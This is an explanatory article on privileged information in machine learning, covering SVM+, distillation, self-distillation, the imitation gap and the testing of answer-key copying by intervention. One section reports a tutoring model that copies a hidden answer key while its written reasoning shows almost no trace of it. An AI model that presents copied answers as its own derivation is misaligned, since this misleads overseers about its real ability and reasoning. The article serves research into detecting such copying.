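# How privileged information teaches models to copy instead of derive

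## What privileged information is and what counts as copying

In machine learning, privileged information is information that is available to some part of the training process but not to the finished model in use. Examples include an answer key, the full state of a simulator, and a worked solution to the problem the model is practising on. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced the idea in 2009, in work on support vector machines. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) explains it with a medical example, in which a classifier decides from a biopsy image whether the tissue is cancerous. During training it can also use an oncologist's report on the image, but at test time it has only the image. In formulas, z stands for the privileged information.

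This kind of help can make learning much faster, but it can also produce a model that copies, guesses, or acts as if it had already read the answer.

### Policies, teachers and training methods

A policy is the rule a model uses to choose its next action from what it can see. The action is a motor command for a robot and the next token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model, which sees the prompt and everything it has written so far. What the model sees is its observation, o, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action a given o. The observation usually leaves out part of the state of the world. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) express this with a filter that turns the full state into an observation. A policy that sees only the filter's output must act identically in any two states that produce the same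 observation.

The student is the policy that developers will deploy. An informed teacher supplies the student's training targets and sees z as well as o, so it acts by π(a | o, z). The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the problem this can cause. A person demonstrating a movement steers around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, and the robot learns to make the same detour when there is no obstacle.

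In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict each next token in finished texts. This gives it detailed feedback, but on texts it didn't write. A model trained only to continue correct text tends to drift once it makes mistakes of its own. Robert and Qader (2026) describe this problem, called exposure bias, in their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, has the model write its own attempts and rewards only those that pass an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches. The model learns from its own text, but it gets only one number for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long. Standard algorithms spread the credit or blame equally over every token. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust the Critic More* that a small slip at the end of a proof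 can therefore count against all the good reasoning before it.

Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's predictions. In the classical version, the student learns from fixed texts that the teacher wrote. In the on-policy version, as *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a target at every token. This normally requires a second, larger model. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) instead uses a copy of the student as the teacher and adds z to its prompt, so the teacher has more information than the student but is no more capable.

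The usual measure of the distance between two sets of predictions P and Q is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where v runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when P and Q agree, and the order matters. Suppose a teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5. With the teacher first (forward KL) the divergence is about 0.37; with the student first (reverse KL) it is about 0.51. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains what this means for training. Forward KL penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher considers likely, so the student spreads out to cover all the teacher's options. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing what the teacher finds unlikely and ignores options the student never tries, so the student tends to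 settle on one.

### Where z can enter

There are four places for z in a training run, and they differ in how much of it can get through to the student.

Privileged information, z, reaches the student most directly through the target it imitates. In OPSD, z shapes that target at every token. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) conditions the teacher's prediction on z and the text so far, and the student's on the text so far alone. Ordinary fine-tuning data can carry z too. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) teaches models to turn literature into research ideas, using examples that a model wrote with privileged notes in its prompt. Without tags or instructions to prevent it, that model copied from the notes or referred to them in all of its outputs. With structured prompts, five of the six strategies tested reduced true leakage to between 0 and 2 per cent.

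Privileged information can also be given to the critic, which estimates partway through an attempt how well the attempt is likely to turn out. Training uses this estimate to decide which steps to encourage. An asymmetric critic sees z while the policy does not. Wen and colleagues show their critic the problem, the partial solution and, where the model has solved the problem before, a known correct solution; the critic outputs a value between 0 and 1. A related method uses z to weight updates. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the correctness of the answer determines whether tokens become more or less likely, and a teacher that sees z determines only the size of the change.

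z can also sit in the grader, as it does in nearly all training with verifiable rewards. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a verifier compares the model's answer with the ground truth and returns a positive or negative reward. The model receives only one number per attempt, so it gets little information about z. The verifier checks only the answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

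Last, z can be in the student's own input, for example as a hint in the prompt or a file in its working folder. The policy can then read the answer directly.

Robotics researchers classify their methods a little differently. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) sorts them into imitation, asymmetric critics, asymmetric world models (learned simulators that train on extra information) and asymmetric representation learning. One system can use z in several places at once. The robot learner in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives data from extra sensors to its critic, its world model, its reward estimate and a separate policy that explores to collect data, while the policy meant for deployment uses the ordinary sensors.

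### Three failures under one word

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In one example, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays was partly recognising which hospital had taken them. In discussions of privileged information, "shortcut" has come to cover three failures with different causes and remedies.

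One is averaging, which happens when the student cannot see z. Weihs and colleagues illustrate it with a row of doors. In a version with four doors, the first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent must find by trial and error. The other three open freely. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the good door changes from episode to episode. A teacher who knows the good door goes straight to it. A student imitating that teacher can't tell the three doors apart, so it learns to pick one at random. Its average reward is −2/3, when it could have got 1 from the coded door. This loss is called the imitation gap. It hardly counts as a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because the student already does badly in training.

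A student may still be able to infer information that it "cannot see" directly. Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. A car with a camera can learn from a teacher that knows the exact layout of the street, because the camera shows most of that layout. But even a highly skilled student cannot work out which door is good today. A worked solution in mathematics falls somewhere between these cases, because a given student may or may not be able to infer it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that the problem determines the solution, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle infer it.

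Causal confusion arises when the student's input includes something that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and its training error is low. It fails on the road because the light doesn't come on until the network brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. An identical network with the dashboard masked out drives well.

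The remaining failure occurs when the student is given z itself and copies the answer from it. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a clear example from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The researchers put a record of a successful run into the model's prompt as a hint. Every such record ends with the action that completes the goal, such as putting the pepper shaker on the countertop. The model often tried that action first, before taking any of the steps that make it possible.

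Showing the student more fixes averaging but can make the other two failures worse, so using a single word for all three does harm. The failures can also occur together. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained by OPSD, which had never seen z as a student, would write that "the reference solution says" something and begin to doubt its own calculation, even though its prompt contained no reference solution. Such traces are leakage, and Yang and colleagues attribute them to the student storing associations between problems and their solutions in its weights.

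### Copying, defined by intervention

A copied answer can be identical to a derived one, so reading the output does not always distinguish them, but changing z can. A model copies from z on a given task if removing z lowers its performance, or if replacing z with a wrong value makes its output follow that value. In the notation of causal inference, do(z = z′) means setting z to z′ by hand, and the second condition concerns how often the model then answers z′. De Haan and colleagues apply the same idea to the brake light, where switching it on or off by hand does not change the expert's braking.

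Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, tested the effect of correct and false answer keys on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 1,000 grade-school word problems. The model got 78.2 per cent right with no key, 89.1 per cent with a private note giving the correct answer, and 61.3 per cent with a note giving the correct answer plus one. In that last condition, 272 of the 387 wrong answers matched the false key. Coincidence cannot explain this, since the model made only 218 errors in total without a key.

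Giving the model a wrong key can also reveal copying that removing the key misses. If the model can solve a problem unaided, it will still solve it without the key, even if it had been copying the answer from it before.

Copying matters in practice because a score earned with z available measures the model and z together, and so overstates what the model can do alone. *DOPD* (2026) uses the term "privilege illusion" for gains that come from unequal information and do not transfer. The model's stated reasoning may also mislead. Shen and colleagues told the model to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem. They then cut off its explanations after the first tenth, hid the key and asked for the answer. The answer was right 12.6 per cent of the time when the explanation had been written with the correct key and 11.3 per cent when it had been written without one, so by this measure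 the early text showed almost no sign of the key.

Researchers have tried similar interventions on the reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one, reruns the model from there and checks whether the final answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys related methods, including planted mistakes and hints. It cites a test in which three reasoning models explained their answers substantially more faithfully than models without reasoning training, though the test used only one kind of hint.

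When only a teacher, a critic or a grader saw z, the student's prompt contains no z to remove, so the intervention has to happen in training. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) sets up a comparison of three teachers for distillation. One sees the problem with the right formula, another sees only what the student sees, and a third gets the formula for a different physical mechanism. If students gain as much from the wrong formula as from the right one, the content of z did not produce the gain. Putting z into the model's own prompt and measuring the change in success would take less compute, but *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* shows with the household tasks that this measures how readily a model can reuse a hint, not what a student learns from a teacher who has read it.

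The definition needs some adjusting for ordinary cases such as an open-book exam. Under the definition, the candidate copies, because their marks fall without the book and a misprinted formula in it will turn up in their answers. But the candidate copies only the formula and still has to work out the answer, which is not in the book. Anyone who describes something as copying should therefore specify both the source and the output. Whether the copying is a fault depends on whether the candidate will have the book on the job.

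Copying is harder to detect when the model has memorised a theorem, because z is then stored in the model and can't simply be taken away. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pupil, Bob, who learns a history chapter by rote and outscores a classmate who understands it. Language models can do something similar. Robert and Qader cite evidence that some can complete half the problem statements of a 2024 mathematics competition from memory. One can test for this by changing the problem so that the stored answer is wrong. If the model gives the old answer, it was recalling it. If it applies the theorem correctly to the new numbers, it knows the theorem, and having memorised it is not a problem.

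A model's use of a permitted search tool fails both halves of the test, because performance drops without the tool and false results produce false answers. Yet ordinary search results are not privileged, since the deployed model will also have the tool. The exam's answer key is privileged even if the model finds it with the same tool. So z has to refer to a piece of information, regardless of the channel it came through.

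When the model checks a worked solution before using it, the two halves of the test give different results. Removing the solution lowers performance, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But when the solution is wrong, the model catches the error and its output does not follow it. This seems unlike copying, though even less like independent work. A sensible reading is that the drop on removal measures how far the score overstates the model's unaided ability, while the wrong value shows whether the model accepts z without checking it. The wrong value has to be plausible, because a model that checks carelessly will reject an absurd solution but still accept one with a single bad step.

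## The original case for privileged information in supervised learning

Human students need far fewer examples than learning machines. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, attribute this to teachers, who give students explanations and comparisons as well as correct answers. Vapnik and Vashist (2009) recount in *A new learning paradigm* that Vapnik first proposed adding such a teacher to machine learning in the afterword to one of his books, where he called the idea "learning using hidden information".

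Supervised learning usually works from pairs (x, y), where x describes an example and y is its label. Vapnik and Vashist's framework works from triples (x, x*, y), where x* is this literature's symbol for the privileged information z. The goal is still to find the rule f(x) that makes the fewest errors on new examples. The privileged information can come from later events. Vapnik and Izmailov give the example of predicting, before an operation, how the patient will be three weeks after it. In this example, x* is past patients' records of complications and later symptoms.

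### SVM+ and the hard examples

The first method for using x* was a variant of the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a plane, and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides of it. Real data rarely allow a clean separation, so each training example has a slack, ξ, which is the amount by which it falls short of the margin. An example with zero slack lies safely on its own side, and one with slack above 1 lies on the wrong side. The SVM chooses the plane, given by w and b, by solving

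$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0,$$

where C sets the price of slack. In SVM+, the slack is no longer a free number for each example. A correcting function computes it from x*:

$$\min_{w,b,w^*,b^*}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2 + C\sum_i (w^*\!\cdot x^*_i+b^*)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ \ge\ 1-(w^*\!\cdot x^*_i+b^*),\quad w^*\!\cdot x^*_i+b^*\ge 0.$$

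The finished classifier is the sign of w·x + b, which doesn't use x*. The privileged information affects w during training only by indicating how hard each example is. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* that slack doesn't exist at prediction time, so the correcting function isn't used after training. If x* is unhelpful, a γ close to zero lets a flexible enough correcting function produce the slacks an ordinary SVM would have chosen. This safeguard requires tuning four settings instead of two, according to Gavrilov's slides *SVM+* (2012).

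An early test used 100 handwritten digits, half fives and half eights, shrunk from 28 × 28 pixels to 10 × 10. A language expert wrote a poetic description of each image. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2012) reproduces one that begins with "a two-part contradictory creature" and goes on to a man throwing a stick. The researchers coded the texts as 21 numerical features, including stability on a scale of 0 to 3 and aggressiveness on a scale of 0 to 2. SVM+ trained on the small images and the descriptions did about as well as a machine trained on the full-size images. The reproduced description never names the digit, but it calls the shape irregular and not very clear, and such remarks help to predict slack.

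Hard examples can also be identified without poetic descriptions. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014) argue in *Learning Using Privileged Information* that, with enough validation data, one can learn a weight for each training example directly. On handwritten digits, an SVM with such weights outperformed SVM+.

### Why knowing the slack speeds up learning

The theoretical case for x* is based on a difference between clean and noisy problems. If some rule in the family under consideration classifies all n training examples correctly, the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If no rule does, the gap between training error and true error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov calculate that reaching the same bound takes 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

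In a clean problem, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate rule, and a rule that errs on 1 per cent of cases will usually make one within a few hundred examples. In a noisy problem, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates, and it takes thousands of examples to tell an error rate of 31 per cent from one of 30 per cent.

Knowing the slack makes a noisy problem behave like a clean one. Suppose an oracle supplies ξ⁰, the slack that each training example has under the best rule in the family. The machine now needs a plane that satisfies every constraint with those slacks filled in, and at least one exists, because the best rule satisfies them all. The machine also has less to estimate. An ordinary SVM must find every coordinate of w and a slack for each example, so it has more unknowns than observations. With the oracle it needs only w. The resulting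 bound holds with probability 1 − η:

$$P(\text{error})\ \le\ P(\xi^0>1)+O^*\!\left(\frac{h-\ln\eta}{n}\right).$$

Here h is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is, and O* leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term on the right is the error of the best rule. The oracle therefore helps the learner approach the best rule based on x with fewer examples, but cannot lower that rule's error.

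But no real teacher knows the slacks. A teacher can only supply x*, and the learner must estimate the slacks from it. In general, that estimate improves at the slow rate of 1/√n, so the learner keeps the fast rate only if x* makes the slacks unusually easy to learn. Vapnik and Izmailov call it a guess that a really intelligent teacher can choose such an x*.

### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed a method that works with any type of classifier, which they called generalized distillation. It begins by fitting a teacher, f_t, to the pairs (x*, y). The teacher then scores every training example, and dividing the scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities gives the soft labels, s. If the teacher gives two classes scores of 4 and 0, the soft label is 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 4. Finally, the student trains on x alone, using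 a mixture of true and soft labels:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_i\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)\Big],\qquad s_i=\sigma\big(f_t(x^*_i)/T\big).$$

The softmax function σ turns scores into probabilities, ℓ measures the mismatch between a label and a prediction, and λ sets how strongly the student imitates the teacher. Privileged information influences the student more directly here than in SVM+ because it shapes the target, as it does in OPSD.

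Lopez-Paz and colleagues tried the method on four artificial problems, each with 50 ordinary features and 200 training examples, and measured accuracy on new data.

| Privileged information | Teacher, using x* at test time | Student without distillation | Student with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance from the class boundary, when the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| A noise-free version of x | 90% | 68% | 70% |
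| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The two large gains came where a simple rule in x existed but 200 examples were too few to find it. When the privileged information was a noise-free version of x, the student gained almost nothing, because what the teacher learned did not help the student remove the noise from its own input. When the relevant features changed from example to example, the correct rule was too complicated for the student's linear model to express.

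On real images, with 300 or 500 training examples, a teacher that saw full-size digits improved a student that saw them at 7 × 7 pixels. The benefit shrank as the sample grew. On noisy colour photographs, distilling from 300 labelled images helped the student only when the teacher also produced soft labels for the other images in the 50,000-image training set, which were unlabelled.

### When the privileged information is the answer

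Suppose that x* is simply y. The teacher then learns to repeat its input, so at T = 1 its soft labels match the true labels and the two parts of the student's loss merge:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y_i,\cdot)+\lambda\,\ell(y_i,\cdot)=\ell(y_i,\cdot).$$

Supervised learning already gives the student the answer to every training example, so training with a teacher who has only the answer key is ordinary training. Raising the temperature softens every label by the same amount, which still doesn't show which examples are hard. With only the labels as privileged information, the correcting function in SVM+ could take just two values, one for each class, so it wouldn't show which examples are hard either.

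Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, tested this case on search results. They created privileged features that predicted the label more and more closely, ending with one identical to it. The student's performance rose at first and then fell. They argue that it fell because a teacher with a near-perfect feature reproduces even the random noise in the labels, which gives the student noisier targets.

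The pattern was similar in data from Amazon, where the task was to rank products by how likely a customer was to buy them. A teacher given the contents of the customer's basket scored 2.29 times the baseline, and its student scored 1.073 times. A teacher given only each product's position on the page scored 1.18 times the baseline, but its student scored 1.078 times.

An informed teacher can also know things that the student has no way to infer. In ordinary prediction this need not do harm. A student that imitates such a teacher without seeing x* learns the average of the teacher's predictions,

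$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,x^*)\,p(x^*\mid x)\,dx^*,$$

which is the best prediction anyone can make from x. Averaging was costly in the row of doors because the agent could have looked for the code instead of guessing, and the teacher never showed it how. A classifier makes a single prediction and has no such alternative. For averaging to cost anything, the task must involve a sequence of decisions in which early steps can gather information. Memorisation can also do harm, but a model can memorise ordinary labels too.

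A poor teacher can still make a supervised student perform worse. On one of the ranking datasets, Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues found that when the teacher received only x*, the student scored 15 per cent below the baseline on the quality of its top eight results. When the teacher received both x and x*, the student scored 4.5 per cent above the baseline.

### Limits on how rich the information can be

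Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, extended the framework with a method called privileged empirical risk minimisation. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation picks the rule with the fewest training errors. In the simplest privileged version, a second rule, φ, reads x* and marks examples to ignore. The learner pays one point for each example that it ignores or misclassifies:

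$$\min_{h,\phi}\ \sum_i \max\big\{\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq y_i],\ \phi(x^*_i)\big\}.$$

Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of this combined problem is d + d*, where d is the VC dimension of the rules that read x and d* is that of the rules that read x*. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, disproved this with an example in which d* equals d and the combined problem has dimension 3d instead of 2d. They also showed that the privileged method can offer a better worst-case guarantee than the ordinary one only if d* is at most about 2.25 times d. Their sufficient condition for an improvement never holds when ordinary training already reaches zero errors.

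This rules out a guarantee in some natural applications, such as using high-resolution scans to train a classifier for low-resolution ones. The result covers only worst cases and this method. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that x* might still make the computation easier, for instance by identifying outliers.

### The dispute over knowledge transfer

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) question whether students learn anything from x* in practice. They repeated the experiments of Lopez-Paz and colleagues with more data and longer training. In the noisy-label problem, the student without a teacher improved from 87 per cent accuracy with 200 examples to 95 per cent with 2,000, while the distilled student scored 95 per cent throughout. On small digit images, the distilled student's advantage disappeared when training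 continued past the original 50 passes through the data.

They traced another reported gain, in predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, to code that divided the teacher's targets by the temperature. This pushed the targets towards zero, and a teacher that always output zero worked best. They also examined TRAM, in which a part of the network that sees x* helps to train features that the student then uses. Replacing x* with zeros did not change the result.

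On four real datasets, neither distillation nor TRAM beat a model trained without privileged information. One task was to predict which shoppers would buy, with clicks as the privileged information. The teacher scored 73.2, the model trained without clicks 63.1 and the distilled student 62.9.

Vapnik claimed that privileged information speeds up learning, so his theory predicts the finding that the benefit fades as data accumulate. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had reported the same fading. The robot-arm and TRAM results are more damaging to the theory, because the gain in those experiments did not depend on the content of x* at all. Provodin and colleagues also object that the artificial problems used near-perfect privileged information, which practitioners are unlikely to have. They accept that their results do not prove transfer impossible.

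The best evidence for transfer involves unlabelled data. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues analyse a linear problem with d ordinary features, in which the privileged features are unrelated to x and explain an amount V of the variance in y. The remaining noise is σ². With n labelled examples and m more that have x and x* but no label, the student's squared error is roughly

$$\frac{d(\sigma^2+V)}{n}\ \text{ without a teacher,}\qquad \frac{d\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{dV}{n+m}\ \text{ with one.}$$

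If σ² = 1, V = 3, n = 100 and m = 900, the teacher cuts the error from 0.04d to 0.013d. If m = 0, the teacher does not reduce the error, and a more exact calculation by Provodin and colleagues gives the distilled student a slightly larger error. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the unlabelled data.

The ranking experiments suggest that x* matters as well. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues compared two teachers that differed only in whether they saw x*. On Yahoo data, the student improved on the baseline by 1 per cent when its teacher had not seen x*, and by 9.5 per cent when its teacher had.

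Bokov and colleagues distinguish the potential of x*, meaning how much better a model could do if it always had x*, from how much of that improvement remains when x* is removed. This dispute tends to conflate the two. For the shoppers, the potential was about ten points, but the student showed no improvement without x*.

Guarantees of a gain also depend on what the student could have worked out alone. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) assumes that the model cannot recover the privileged information from its context, because either the model is too limited or the data are too few. Robotics researchers, by contrast, consider privileged information safe when the student can reconstruct it. Both conditions hold when the information is present in x but the student would not find it from its examples alone. For example, in the experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the student could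 see all three relevant features but didn't know which of its 50 features they were.

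## When the student cannot see what its teacher sees

The row of doors illustrated the imitation gap, the performance a student loses by imitating a teacher whose choices depend on z. Weihs and colleagues use the term slightly differently, to mean any difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the student learns from it.

### Why the student learns an average

Imitation training looks for the student policy π with the smallest average KL divergence from the teacher's policy, π_T:

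$$L(\pi)=\mathbb E_{o,z}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid o,z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

For each observation o, the student must settle on one set of probabilities, whatever z happens to be. The natural candidate is the teacher's behaviour averaged over the values that z might have, given o:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_z p(z\mid o)\,\pi_T(a\mid o,z).$$

To see that this is the best the student can do, insert the average into the log ratio inside the KL divergence:

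$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid o,z)}{\pi(a\mid o)}=\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid o,z)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)}+\log\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}.$$

The last term doesn't contain z, so averaging it over z and the teacher's actions gives the divergence of π from the averaged teacher. The average of the middle term is the conditional mutual information I(A; Z | O), which measures how much knowing z changes the prediction of the teacher's action for someone who already knows o. The loss is therefore

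$$L(\pi)=\mathbb E_o\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]+I(A;Z\mid O).$$

Training can reduce the divergence to zero by making π equal to the averaged teacher. The mutual information depends only on the teacher and on how z varies, so a larger student or a longer training run leaves it unchanged.

Weihs and colleagues prove the averaging result for imitation learning in general. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) and Yang and colleagues prove the decomposition for OPSD. *PAST* adds that when a student is too limited to represent the average exactly, training still moves it as close to the average as it can get. These results apply to forward KL. With reverse KL, the best student follows a geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, so it avoids any action that the teacher rules out under some possible value of z.

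### Two doors and a price for looking

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent can open a door immediately, or look first, which reduces its reward by 0.1. An informed teacher knows where the prize is, so it always opens the right door without looking and earns 1.

The student can't tell the two situations apart, so it learns to open each door half the time and never to look. It earns 0.5 on average. The best policy without z is to look and then open the right door, which earns 0.9. The student earns 0.5 less than the teacher. Not knowing z accounts for 0.1 of this difference, and the other 0.4 is the imitation gap.

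The teacher always gives probability 1 to a door to which the student gives probability 1/2, so the loss that remains is log 2, or about 0.69. This is also the mutual information, since the teacher's choice depends entirely on which of two equally likely doors has the prize. Policies that earn more have a higher imitation loss:

| Student's policy | Average reward | Imitation loss at the first step |
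|---|---|---|
| Open a door at random | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Look 90% of the time, otherwise open a door at random | 0.86 | 3.00 |
| Always look first | 0.90 | Infinite |

This loss penalises the student for looking, because the teacher never looks. Minimising it will therefore remove any tendency to look that the student started with.

The gap can be much larger when mistakes carry large penalties. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version with gold worth 10 behind one door and a tiger with a penalty of 100 behind the other. Listening subtracts 1 and, in the simplest case, always reveals where the tiger is. Without discounting of later rewards, the imitator averages −45 and an agent that listens gets 9. The paper also describes a fruit-picking robot that learns from people who can feel whether a fruit is ripe. The robot has no sense of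 touch, so when it is unsure about a fruit, it should turn it around and look at the other side, which its teachers never needed to do.

Weihs and colleagues tested a similar case in a simulated grid. The agent had to cross a field of lava in the dark, but it could flip a switch to light the field for the rest of the run. The teacher already had the shortest path, so it never flipped the switch. Imitation scored 0 out of a possible 1. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also scored 0, because an agent taking random steps in the dark almost always walks into the lava. A method that imitated the teacher only where the student could reproduce its actions scored 0.8, which shows that the task was solvable.

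### The lighthouse

A student can sometimes gather information just by walking, without a separate action for looking. In the lighthouse problem of Weihs and colleagues, the student starts in the middle of a line, and the goal is at one end. The student sees only a short distance in each direction, while the teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. A sensible student would choose a direction and keep going, then turn round if it saw that the goal wasn't at that end.

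A student trained by imitation instead learns to choose each step at random until it can see an end. Before then, its situation looks the same whether the goal is on the left or the right, and the teacher advises going left in half of these cases and right in the other half. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, the sensible policy takes 19 steps on average. The imitator takes 91, because a random walk takes 81 steps on average to get nine steps from where it started, and the rest of the journey averages another ten.

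Weihs and colleagues also trained agents on a two-dimensional version, with the goal in one of the four corners of a square. They paired students with teachers that could see equally far or further, and trained 25 students per pairing. Students performed almost optimally when the teacher could see only as far as they could, because such a teacher has to search for the goal and so demonstrates searching. When the teacher could see even slightly further, the students did much worse. Increasing the difference beyond that had irregular effects, and the largest differences did not always produce the worst students.

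### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still leave its student unchanged. In their construction, the task is to write T binary digits that are all the same. The student starts by choosing each digit with a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), which is 1 in 512 for ten digits. The teacher's privileged information is the student's complete attempt, including the digits after the position where the teacher is giving advice. At every position, the teacher outputs the last digit of that attempt, so when it writes its own answer, all the digits match.

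In distillation, however, the student writes the attempt and the teacher only supplies a target at each position. That target is the attempt's last digit, a coin flip unrelated to anything the student has written so far. Averaged over all attempts that begin the same way, the teacher gives 0 and 1 equal probability, as the student already does, so exact distillation changes nothing. The divergence between teacher and student is still log 2 at every position, all of it mutual information. The student could have solved the task by repeating its first digit, but the teacher's targets never favour this.

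In this artificial example, z is the student's own future text instead of an answer key or a worked solution. The example shows that neither a teacher's success rate nor its divergence from the student is enough to predict whether the student will improve, though it doesn't show how often real teachers fail in this way. Feng and colleagues also give a condition for some benefit to transfer. Averaged over z, the teacher must favour tokens that raise the chance of success when the student completes the rest of the answer itself.

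### When the student can work out what matters

The mutual information is zero when the teacher's action is independent of z given the student's observation:

$$A \perp Z \mid O.$$

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) states that an equivalent condition is sufficient for a zero imitation gap. The condition holds if the student can infer everything in z that affects the teacher's choice, or if the teacher ignores z. The observation can include the student's memory, so information missing from a single camera image may be available from the last few seconds.

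A student can also do well when the condition fails. Two worked solutions to the same problem might call the unknown x or n. A teacher reading one of them will be more likely to use that solution's letter, so its tokens depend on z, but the student earns the same reward with either letter. Mutual information measures how imperfect the student's imitation must be, which can be very different from how much reward the student loses as a result.

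In one self-driving experiment, the student could see most of what mattered. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, first trained a teacher in the CARLA simulator on about four hours of driving by an automatic expert. The teacher saw a map from above with the exact positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a student that had only a forward-facing camera, its speed and a navigation command. The car was at the bottom edge of the teacher's map, so the map mostly covered the road ahead, where the student's camera pointed.

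Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to splitting the task between teacher and student. Learning to drive directly from images means learning to see and to act at the same time. Their teacher only had to learn to act, and the student could then concentrate on learning to see. Unlike a recording of an expert, the teacher could also advise the student in any situation the student got into, and could show at each moment what it would do if told to turn left, turn right, go straight or follow the lane.

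The student was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. That benchmark did not count collisions or running red lights as failures, so a stricter one called NoCrash is more informative. On NoCrash, the student beat the previous best system by 18 percentage points in dense traffic, the hardest condition. In most conditions, it also committed at most a tenth as many infractions as that system.

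Walking robots can recover privileged information that no single observation contains. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with access to 17 numbers describing its circumstances, including the friction of the ground, the weight of its load and the strength of its motors. A small network compressed these into eight numbers, which the walking policy used to adjust its movements. A real robot has no direct access to this information, so *RMA* trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's own states and actions over the previous half-second.

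This works because the difference between how the policy commands a joint to move and how it actually moves depends on factors such as friction and load. The estimate doesn't have to identify the true friction or load, as long as it leads to the right movement. The robot also gets this evidence just by walking, so it didn't need to learn a separate way of gathering information that its teacher had never used. To prepare the estimator for mistakes, Kumar and colleagues trained it on runs in which the robot acted on the estimator's imperfect output.

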